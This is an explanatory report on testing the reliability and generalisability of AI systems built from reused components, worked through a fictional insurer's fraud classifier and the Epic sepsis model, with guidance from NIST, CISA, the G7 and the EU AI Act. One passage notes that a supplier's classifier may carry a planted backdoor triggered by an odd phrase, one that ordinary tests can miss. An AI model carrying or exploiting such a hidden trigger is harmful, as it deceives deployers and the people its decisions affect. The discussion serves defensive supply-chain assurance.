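# Measuring the generalisability and reliability of AI systems built on reused or third-party components

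## What reuse means and what has to be measured

Organisations seldom build every part of an AI system themselves. They download a model trained by someone else, pay for access to a model on another company's machines, buy data, or connect the system to outside software. Each of these parts is a component of the finished system. The supplier is whoever made or hosts the component, and the deployer is whoever puts the finished system to use and is responsible for how it performs. NIST's *Manage*, a page of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual reason for reusing models, which is that most organisations may lack the resources to build their own.

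Suppliers usually publish scores for their components, measured on their own data, under their own conditions, with the version they had at the time. A deployer needs to know whether the component performs as well on different cases and whether it will still do so next year, and has to take its own measurements to find out.

### An insurer's claims system

A fictional insurer handles household claims with a system built largely from third-party components. A customer writes in about a burst pipe. A language model, which its supplier hosts and the insurer accesses over the internet, extracts the date, type of damage and amount from the letter and enters them in a form. An external address-lookup tool converts the address to a standard format. A fraud classifier then scores the claim from 0 to 1, and claims above a set score go to a human investigator.

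The classifier is a pretrained model that a software firm trained on motor claims. The insurer downloaded a copy and trained it further on a bought dataset of household claims, each labelled "honest" or "fraudulent". The classifier, language model, dataset and lookup tool are the system's four outside components. The insurer and all figures about it are fictional.

### Reliability and generalisability

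Reliability is how dependably a system does what its deployer requires of it, over repeated use, over time and under ordinary disturbances. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties any claim of reliability to a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For the insurer, "the system is reliable" means little until someone has decided whether a two-day delay counts as a failure and whether the reliability claim covers the week after a storm.

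Average accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring consistency across repeated runs. If the language model fills in the form correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten of ten runs right. For roughly this reason, Pan and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and how often all repeated trials succeed.

Generalisability is how far performance measured in one setting holds in another. It is threatened by distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. But a shift can be harmless. If the insurer redesigns its claim form and customers start writing longer letters, the language model may still process them as accurately as it did the short ones.

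A system can have either property without the other. Say the insurer tries out two fraud classifiers, A and B, both trained on motor claims. On motor claims, A catches 80 frauds in every 100, month after month, and gives the same claim the same score each time. On household claims it catches 50. Classifier B catches 70 in 100 on motor claims and 70 in 100 on household claims, but it depends on a data feed that often fails to answer, so its catch swings between 50 and 90 from one month to the next. A is reliable in the setting its makers had in mind and generalises badly. B generalises well on average, and nobody could plan an investigation team around it. (The generalisation gap, performance in the old setting minus performance in the new, is 30 points for A and zero for B.)

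Engineers who test components tend to care more about reliability than about adaptability to new domains. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 22 practitioners rated 30 testable qualities of a machine-learning component. Reliability, in the narrow sense of working without failure under normal operation, ranked in the top five for importance. Domain adaptability, the ability of a component trained in one domain to work in a related one, ranked in the bottom five, although respondents thought it comparatively hard to test. The survey was small and by invitation, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. However, a deployer who reuses someone else's model relies on domain adaptability from the first day.

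Lewis and colleagues also separate the properties a team can test on a component alone from those it can test only on the whole system. For instance, the team needs the whole system to test whether a component slows down other software on the same machine. The insurer also can't calculate the reliability of the whole system by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. Pan and colleagues warn against this without evidence that the parts fail independently. In the claims system they plainly would not, because a misread address makes the lookup fail, and the failed lookup leaves the classifier missing an input.

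### How reuse causes trouble

The most common problem is probably a mismatch between the setting a component was built for and the one it is reused in. The software firm's motor claims contain bumpers and number plates, while the insurer's claims contain ceilings and carpets. The classifier has no fault as delivered, and its published score may be accurate for motor claims.

A component can also have a fault before it is reused. The seller of the dataset may have labelled honest claims as fraudulent. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the classifier, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the claim. Adding more ordinary test cases may not expose the backdoor, because none of them may contain the phrase. NIST notes that pretrained models make bad outcomes hard to anticipate, and that sparse documentation makes it harder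 to trace a failure to its cause.

Components can also change after adoption. The language model's supplier can replace the model without changing its name, and the lookup tool can start returning the postcode in a different field. Pan and colleagues treat test evidence as valid only for the exact configuration tested, so they require the deployer to record any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects.

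These problems are easy to confuse from the outside. If the insurer catches fewer frauds in June than in March, the cause could be a new kind of customer, a bad batch of labels that is only now having an effect, or an unannounced update to the language model. Sometimes no single component seems to be at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair.

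### Reading a test result

All the measurements are samples, so the insurer needs a way to tell a real difference from chance. Explaining how to do this mostly requires four terms.

A confidence interval is a range around a measured figure that accounts for chance variation in the sample. Suppose the classifier catches 160 of 200 known frauds, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 86%. The "95%" means that if the insurer drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. With only 50 frauds and the same 80%, the interval would be wider, at about 69% to 91%.

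A two-sample test compares two sets of results and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The insurer has 160 catches out of 200 in March and 144 out of 200 in June. It can run the test by pooling the 400 results, shuffling them into two random groups of 200, recording the difference between the groups, and repeating this thousands of times. About 8 shuffles in 100 give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the insurer has decided to raise an alarm only when that figure is below 5 in 100, it does not raise one.

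That cut-off sets the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a problem when there is none. At five per cent, a weekly check gives two or three false alarms a year on a system that has not changed.

A test's power is how often it detects a problem of a given size when there is one. If the true catch rate fell from 80% to 72%, samples of 200 would reveal the fall somewhat less than half the time. To detect it four times in five, the insurer would need around 470 known frauds from each period, more than twice as many as it has for March or for June. So a test that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless someone has worked out its power beforehand.

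All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. Pan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in California, where operators report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's reports suggested that these events fell by about 2% a month per mile between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events were independent, the 95% interval would run from a fall of about 4% to no change, which looks like modest progress. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for that extra variation widens the interval to between a 5% fall and a 1% rise, so the trend can no longer be distinguished from chance. Insurance claims cluster in the same way, since one storm can lead to hundreds of near-identical letters.

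### What the deployer can see

The tests the insurer can run depend on its access to each component. The table is ordered from most access to least, and a deployer at one level can also run the tests in the rows below it.

| Access | What the deployer sees | Tests this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | The numbers inside the model, and the examples it learned from | Freezing an exact copy; retraining; searching the model's internals for planted behaviour; checking whether test cases also appear in the training data |
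| Hosted model that returns token probabilities | The answer, with the probability the model gave to each piece of text (token) | Direct checks of stated confidence against results; detection of small changes from few queries |
| Hosted model that returns text only | The answer | Scoring answers against known correct ones; repeating a question to measure consistency; comparing samples of answers from two dates |

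The lower two rows differ mainly in how many queries the insurer needs. Suppose the language model has to label a letter "water" or "fire", and its probability for "water" drops from 0.92 to 0.88 between two dates. If the supplier returns probabilities, one or two queries on each date may be enough to see the drop, apart from small numerical noise. If the supplier returns only text, the insurer has to repeat the query and count the labels, and it would need about 900 answers on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

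Testers who lack a model's training data cannot make up for it by querying the model. A model that was trained on the test questions will score too well on them, which is called leakage. One respondent to the survey by Lewis and colleagues said that testers can prevent leakage with traditional models, but can never rule it out with a language model whose training data they do not know. The insurer's best defence is to test on letters it has never published or sent to a supplier.

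In practice, a component can fall between levels. Many suppliers release a model's weights but not its training data. The insurer can freeze and inspect its fraud classifier, for example, but cannot check the data the software firm trained it on. The address tool belongs in effect to the bottom row, because the insurer can see only its answers. The insurer can read every line of the bought dataset and still not know how the seller's staff chose the labels.

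### What the NIST framework asks for

The best-known public list of these duties in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that NIST released in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Three of the outcomes directly concern reused components.

Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation demonstrates that the system it will deploy is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed. Under MANAGE 3.1, it regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources, and applies and documents controls on them. MANAGE 3.2 extends regular monitoring and maintenance to the pretrained models used in development. For the insurer, MANAGE 3.1 covers all four outside components, and MANAGE 3.2 applies specifically to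 the classifier.

NIST's suggested actions for third-party components include keeping documentation, setting up a testing process, preparing for failures, and watching for warning signs such as irregular releases or sparse documentation. NIST suggests listing pretrained models in the system's inventory and monitoring them independently and continually. It also suggests retiring any component or model that exceeds the organisation's risk tolerance.

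NIST does not specify how large a generalisation gap is acceptable, how many cases are enough for a demonstration, or what "regularly" means. It leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so the insurer has to set its own threshold. Suppose the insurer requires the classifier to catch at least 75% of frauds. The result of 160 out of 200 (80%) passes if the threshold applies to the measured rate, but narrowly fails if it applies to the lower end of the confidence interval. NIST says that measurements should include measures of uncertainty, which favours using the lower end but does not require it.

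ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports a letter in which the American Bankers Association and other trade groups praised the framework's voluntary and non-prescriptive approach for its flexibility across jurisdictions. That flexibility also means two insurers can both claim to follow the framework while one demands a 75% catch rate and the other 50%, so it works better as a list of tasks than as a standard to pass.

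NIST is also rewriting the framework. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency has since updated, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The three outcomes above mention none of these, so they may well survive. In their February 2026 letter, the trade groups refer to "targeted modifications" and urge the Commerce Department to keep the core structure.

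No revised version appears to have come out by the autumn of 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", the term in the page's title, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the next edition may have a different title.

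## Recording what the system is built from

Most of the deployer's later work depends on an inventory of the system's components. A good inventory describes each component in enough detail to show which copy is in use and where it came from. Without one, an insurer, for example, can't be sure that the classifier it tested in March is the one scoring claims in June.

### Finding the components

Most programs list their software libraries in a file that installation tools read automatically, but models have no such standard place. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models for their main functions. In 236 of them (59%), developers named the models only in the program code. Another 80 projects named some of their models in documentation or a settings file, and 85 (21%) named all of them there. Complete lists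 would have been most useful for projects with several models, but only 13.5% of those had one, compared with 29.5% of projects with a single model.

So the insurer has to search the code. Yasmin and colleagues started from each line of code that loads a model and worked outwards to the functions that call it. In a pilot of about 120 projects, they found more than 95% of the model-related activity within three or four steps of the loading line. They still had to trace some model names by hand, because a program can keep the name in a variable or read it from a settings file.

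A code search would find the insurer's classifier and the internet addresses of the language model and the lookup tool. It might well miss the dataset the insurer bought and used in training, because the running system never opens it. Contracts and purchase records are probably the best way to find parts like that.

### What to record

For each component, the insurer records the exact version, file hash, source, parent model, training data, licence, role in the system and responsible person. A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The parent model is the one that someone trained further to make the current model, and the chain of parents is the model's lineage. The example entry below, for the fraud classifier, uses invented details and has two extra rows for tests and reviews.

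| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Household fraud classifier |
| Version | 1.2, trained by the insurer in February 2026 |
| File hash (SHA-256, a standard method) | File in use: 9f2c…e41b. Original download: 47a0…c8d3 |
| Source | Software firm's website, 12 January 2026; then trained further in-house |
| Parent model | The firm's motor fraud classifier, version 3.1. Earlier parents: unknown |
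| Training data | Parent: motor claims, details withheld by the firm. Further training: bought household claims, 2025 edition, labelled "honest" or "fraudulent"; labelling method unknown |
| Licence | Commercial; allows further training, forbids resale |
| Role | Scores each claim from 0 to 1; high scores go to an investigator |
| Responsible person | Head of claims analytics |
| Test evidence | Caught 160 of 200 known frauds in March, 144 of 200 in June |
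| Last review | 30 June 2026 |

The entry has two hashes because further training changed the file. The insurer can compare the first with the copy now in use and the second with the file the software firm says it shipped. A model usually consists of more than one file. Yasmin and colleagues count vocabulary files and configuration settings among the parts a model needs to work correctly, so the insurer should hash those too.

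We distinguish "unknown" from "withheld" because *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, asks whoever writes such a record to say which of the two applies to any missing information. The insurer can negotiate in the next contract for details the firm is withholding, but there may be nothing to negotiate for if the firm doesn't know them either.

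The role needs its own field because one model can do several jobs. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that uses the same model to split text into pieces and to classify it. Replacing that model would change both steps.

It also helps to name one responsible person, because problems with reused models can take a long time to fix. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) compared 840 model-related issue reports from 31 open-source projects with 7,533 other reports and found that the model-related issues took significantly longer to resolve.

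### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a similar list in a standard format that software can read, and a supplier can pass it on to customers. Security teams already use these bills for ordinary software, for example to check whether a newly reported flaw affects the programs they run. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that these bills should also cover AI models and the data they depend on.

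The latest official guidance specific to AI is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission. They sort the minimum elements into seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. For each model, they ask for details including the version, producer, hash, licence, training methods and lineage. For each dataset, they ask where the data came from and how its makers collected, processed and labelled it.

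The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies intend it to supplement the general rules for software, which CISA updated in July 2026. Those rules call for a new bill of materials with every release and a revised one when the author finds an error. But they let authors leave out files that are not code. A supplier might think this exception covers a model's weights or training data, so a deployer should ask for the AI fields by name.

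Bills of materials work poorly for hosted models. A supplier that doesn't share its model files may give the customer no hash to record, and the G7 agencies tell anyone writing a bill without access to the file to mark the hash as unknown. CISA also notes that cloud software changes so often that a new bill for every change could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

The insurer could hold a complete bill of materials and still not know how many frauds the classifier catches. The G7 performance cluster has only two elements, one for security metrics such as resistance to manipulation and one for operational measures such as uptime and response time. A supplier can describe a model's known weaknesses elsewhere in the bill or link to published research, but any scores there would come from the supplier's own setting.

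### Hashes, signatures and pinning

To check a hash, the insurer recalculates it from its own copy of the file and compares the result with the recorded hash. If they match, the copy is for all practical purposes identical to the recorded file, since nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. However, a hash from the same web page as the file offers little protection against an attacker who can replace both.

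A cryptographic signature deals with that problem. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the insurer checks the signature with a matching public key that it obtained separately. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature is still valid if the supplier unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor. In the G7 guidance, the signature goes on the bill of materials, so it protects the model indirectly, through the model's hash in the bill.

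Pinning means setting the system to load a specific version of a component instead of the newest one. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of pretrained models, keeps a history of each model's files, and developers can choose a version from it with an optional setting called the revision. Yasmin and colleagues found that only 47 of their 401 projects (12%) specified a version of any model. A revision can be a label that the model's owner can move to a different version, so the safest pin is the long identifier of a single saved version.

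The insurer can pin the exact version of its classifier by keeping its own copy and checking the hash each time the system starts. It can pin the hosted language model only to a version name, so it needs separate tests to detect changes made under the same name.

None of these checks measures performance. A classifier that misses half of household frauds can still have a matching hash, a valid signature and a pinned version. Pinning also keeps a model's faults in place until someone upgrades it.

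The checks can tie a test result to a particular file, so the insurer can show that at least the classifier is still the one it tested.

### Measuring the inventory

The insurer can't tell from the inventory whether anything is missing from it. It needs a separate count, from code searches, contracts and network records. Suppose the insurer does this count on 1 September 2026 and finds all four outside components, but the inventory lists only three because the claims department bought the lookup tool without telling anyone.

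| Measure | Formula | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Share listed | Components with an entry ÷ components found | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Share pinned | Components fixed to one version ÷ components found | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Share with a known parent | Models with a recorded parent, or recorded as having none ÷ models found | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Share with test evidence | Components with a test result for the version in use ÷ components found | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
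| Days since last review | Today's date − date of last review | 63 for the classifier |

The formulas divide by the number of components found. If the insurer divided by the number of entries instead, the calculation would omit the lookup tool and the share listed would always be 100%.

Only the classifier has current test evidence. The insurer tested the language model in the spring but moved to a newer version in August, so that result is no longer current. The pinned share depends on what the insurer accepts as a pin, and would fall to 50% if the insurer counted only files whose hashes it can check.

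The insurer should report the oldest review date, because an average can hide a component that nobody has reviewed for years. The lookup tool has never been reviewed, so the insurer should report its review date as "never" instead of leaving it out. With so few components, the raw counts are more informative than the percentages.

### How models change within a project

The 2026 study by Banyongrakkul and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly an inventory goes out of date. They collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use models from Hugging Face. They compared consecutive releases, starting from each project's first release with a model, which left 2,814 pairs from 3,265 releases in 310 projects.

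For each release, the researchers searched the code for commands that load a model and counted how many places load each one. They then compared each release with the next. For example, if one release loads model A in two places and models B and C in one place each, and the next loads A, B, D and E in one place each, there are two removals (one use of A, and C) and two additions (D and E). They counted an addition and a removal as a replacement only if both occurred in the same file and the same code change, and the code or the developer's message made the intention explicit.

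Models changed in 14.4% of the pairs (406) and libraries in 38.1%. This comparison probably makes models look more stable than they are, because it counts updates to new library versions, which made up 39% of the library changes, but can't detect when a supplier replaces a model's files under the same name. Only 16% of the 539 distinct models had any sign of a version in their names. Even without the version updates, the projects made about six times as many library changes as model changes, although some of that difference may reflect projects using more libraries than models.

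Additions made up 88.6% of the model changes and removals 8.3%, compared with 37.6% and 23.1% for libraries. An addition can be a new use of a model the project already had. A development line is a series of successive releases, and a project can have more than one. Only 85 of the 451 lines showed net growth in models, and the median among those 85 ended with twice as many models as it started with.

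Developers gave reasons for 328 of the 1,426 model changes. The most common, at 37%, was to add a new function, such as image generation or speech recognition. A model for a new task rarely makes the old one redundant, so developers usually keep both. Another 33% of the explained changes were made to fill gaps in testing. Developers added a second model to check the first, or a small one to make automated tests cheaper. One project added multilingual models to test how its software split up text in nine African languages. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found no equivalent reason for library changes. The insurer should therefore list test-only models too, and record their role as "testing", so that nobody later mistakes one for a working part of the claims system.

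Developers documented 37.9% of the model changes, compared with 66.7% of a sample of 420 library changes. The researchers chose fixed numbers of each type of change for that sample, so replacements made up 50 of the 420 although they were only 0.35% of all library changes. The 66.7% is therefore a poor estimate for all library changes, but developers documented library changes more often than model changes within every type, so they probably do so overall. They documented only 16.8% of model removals. Developers explained 61% of the model changes they documented, compared with 21% of the documented library changes.

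Only 17% of the documents that mentioned a model change were release notes. Most were messages attached to actual or proposed code changes. A deployer who relies on a supplier's release notes would probably miss most model changes.

All of this evidence comes from fairly active open-source projects in one programming language, and the method can miss models named in settings files. An insurer's code may be better or worse documented, but the insurer can run the same kind of comparison on its own releases and hold back any that load a model with no inventory entry.

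### What suppliers must disclose under EU law

Much of an inventory entry depends on information that only the supplier has, and the European Union's AI Act requires some suppliers to provide it.

Article 53 applies to suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. They must write documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, and keep it up to date. It has to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

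- the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software and tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier curated it

Annex XII does not require a file hash or test scores. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from the annex's requirements if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk.

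Article 25 applies to components of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The company responsible for such a system must have a written agreement with each supplier of its components. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

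The two articles apply from different dates. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so its information duties move to the same dates. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), following the voluntary G7 guidance could also help companies comply with some of the Act's requirements.

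For an insurer in the EU, these rules would cover only a small part of the claims system. Article 53 would apply to the language model. The fraud classifier is not a general-purpose model, and the claims system is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. If the system is not high-risk, the software firm, the dataset seller and the operator of the lookup tool would have no duty under either article to inform the insurer. The insurer would have to write its requirements into its contracts, which could include notice before each change and the file hashes and test results that Annex XII leaves out.

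## Testing a reused model in its new setting

An external validation tests a finished model on data from outside the setting where its developer built it. The deployer can then compare the model's local score with the supplier's published one. The insurer needs this test before it uses its fraud classifier to refer any customer to an investigator.

### Setting up the test

The insurer starts by writing down what it will use the classifier for. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "picks out household claims for an investigator to read, using only what the customer has sent in by the day of the claim", rather than just "detects fraud". This description determines which claims belong in the test and what information the classifier may use. An investigator's notes, for instance, have to be left out because they don't exist yet when the classifier runs.

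The sample should come from those claims, and neither the software firm nor the dataset seller should have seen it. The insurer also has to leave out everything it used for its own further training. The easiest way to do this is probably to take claims that arrived after training finished, including some from difficult periods such as the week after a storm.

Because fraud is rare, testing on a random sample takes a lot of labelling. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the insurer has to label about 10,000 random claims to find 200 frauds. In March it reduced the labelling by using 200 known frauds from its files. But this left out the frauds that nobody had noticed, which may well be harder for the classifier to detect too, so the March result could overstate how much fraud it catches.

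To check, the insurer can investigate some of the claims that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose the classifier flags 1,140 of 10,000 claims, and investigators confirm 160 of them as fraud. They also examine a random 1,000 of the 8,860 unflagged claims and find 5 frauds, which suggests about 44 among all the unflagged claims. The estimated catch rate is then 160 ÷ (160 + 44), or 78%. Because this estimate is based on only 5 missed frauds, the true figure could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. The insurer could therefore use this check to tell whether the classifier misses most frauds, but not whether it misses a few more than the files suggest.

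The people who label the claims need a written definition of fraud that covers cases such as a customer who had a real flood but claims for a second carpet. They should not see the classifier's scores. It helps if two people label each claim independently, because frequent disagreement means the definition needs revising.

The insurer then chooses its measures and pass marks before anyone runs the classifier, because afterwards it would be too tempted to prefer whichever measure looks best. The pass mark also determines the sample size. If the true catch rate is 80% and the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach 75%, the insurer needs more than 500 known frauds for a four-in-five chance of passing. With 200, the classifier would probably fail even though it is good enough.

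During the test, the classifier stores its scores without showing them to investigators. If investigators could see the scores, they would examine the high-scoring claims most closely and find most of their frauds there, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

### Comparing the local result with the supplier's

The catch rate, technically called sensitivity, is the share of frauds that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of honest claims that it does not flag. Suppose the software firm claims 90% sensitivity. The insurer's March result was 80% (160 of 200 frauds), so the generalisation gap is 10 percentage points.

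The claimed 90% is well above the 95% confidence interval for the local figure, which is about 74% to 85% by the Wilson method. (This method is a little more accurate than the shortcut that gave the earlier 74% to 86%.) If the classifier caught 90% of local frauds, the chance of it catching 160 or fewer in a sample of 200 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The supplier's figure is also an estimate. If the supplier tested only 100 frauds, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The insurer should therefore ask how many frauds the 90% is based on.

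The gap also combines the effects of two changes, because the firm tested its original motor classifier on motor claims and the insurer tested a further-trained version on household claims. The insurer still has the original download, so it can run that version on the same 200 claims. If the original catches 130 of them (65%), then the move to household claims lowered the rate by 25 points and the further training raised it by 15.

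### When the thing to detect is rarer

A classifier can keep its sensitivity and specificity in the new setting and still disappoint its users. This example compares the results for 10,000 claims at two levels of fraud, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

| | Fraud is 20% of claims | Fraud is 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 200 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged | 800 | 980 |
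| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV). In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × fraud rate) ÷ [sensitivity × fraud rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate)]

With fraud at 2%, investigators would spend five days out of six on honest customers. The classifier's error rate on honest claims is unchanged, but more of the claims are honest. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2% to bring the PPV back to 69%. Developers often add extra positive cases to a test set to have enough to count, so a supplier's PPV may be based on a higher fraud rate than any insurer sees. The insurer can recalculate the PPV using its own fraud rate.

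### Weak groups and wrong probabilities

The gap and the PPV both average over many claims, so the insurer needs other measures to find misleading scores or a group of claims that the classifier handles badly.

| Measure | Formula | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | Score in the original setting − score in the new one | The model does worse overall on the new cases |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest value, among all groups, of correct answers ÷ cases in the group | A good average hides a group the model handles badly |
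| Expected calibration error (ECE) | For each band of scores, take the difference between the average score and the actual share of frauds, ignoring the sign; then average over the bands, weighting each by its share of cases | The scores are too high or too low to use as probabilities |
| Brier score | The average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest | The scores are wrong as probabilities, or fail to separate frauds from honest claims |

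Suppose the classifier is right on 570 of 600 water claims (95%), 264 of 300 theft claims (88%) and 66 of 100 storm claims (66%). Its overall accuracy is 90% and its worst-group accuracy is 66%. According to *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), researchers in several lines of work on changing data worry about strong averages that mask fragile results for minority groups. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a classifier that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. The insurer would do better to apply the same minimum to sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier flags.

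Which group scores worst depends partly on chance. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 80% for each of eight claim types, and the insurer tests it on 25 frauds of each type. More often than not, at least one type will score 68% or lower. So the insurer should choose a few groups in advance and collect more cases for any group that scores badly before acting on the result.

For calibration, take 1,000 claims in three bands:

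| Claims | Average score | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 8 (1%) |
| 150 | 0.30 | 15 (10%) |
| 50 | 0.80 | 20 (40%) |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.082. If all the claims in a band have the same score, the Brier score is about 0.049. This is worse than the 0.041 a model would get by giving every claim a score of 0.043, the overall fraud rate (43 of the 1,000 claims). That model would also have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't tell fraudulent claims from genuine ones, so ECE alone is not enough to judge a model. The insurer's model does rank claims well, since fraud is 40 times as common in the top band as in the bottom one. If the insurer replaces the three scores with 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, the Brier score falls to 0.033. The insurer would need fresh claims to confirm that the new values hold.

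### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation of a reused model comes from American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own information sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

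Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

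Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, and it cited a separate study of 11,500 patients that linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and the share of cases missed, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

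The result is harder to interpret because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician acted. His team used criteria closer to those of the US health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, only based on a different definition. The fall of 0.13 to 0.20 in AUROC therefore doesn't measure generalisation alone, because the two figures rest on different definitions. The Michigan definition was closer to what a hospital would want to know, though, and the model did badly by it.

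Later tests of this first version gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments during 2023, with the alert threshold set at 6, the level they say Epic recommended. When they counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time in the hospital stay, sensitivity was about 41% and PPV was 31%. A hospital that hadn't chosen its time window in advance could have reported either pair of figures.

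Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Unlike the first, it can be trained on each hospital's own records before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

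| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among tested visits | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version outperformed it at every one. But a threshold chosen at one hospital would not have worked at another. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

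The PPV row shows how prevalence affects PPV in real patients. MetroHealth had much better specificity than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's sepsis rate, Oregon's PPV would have been about 8%.

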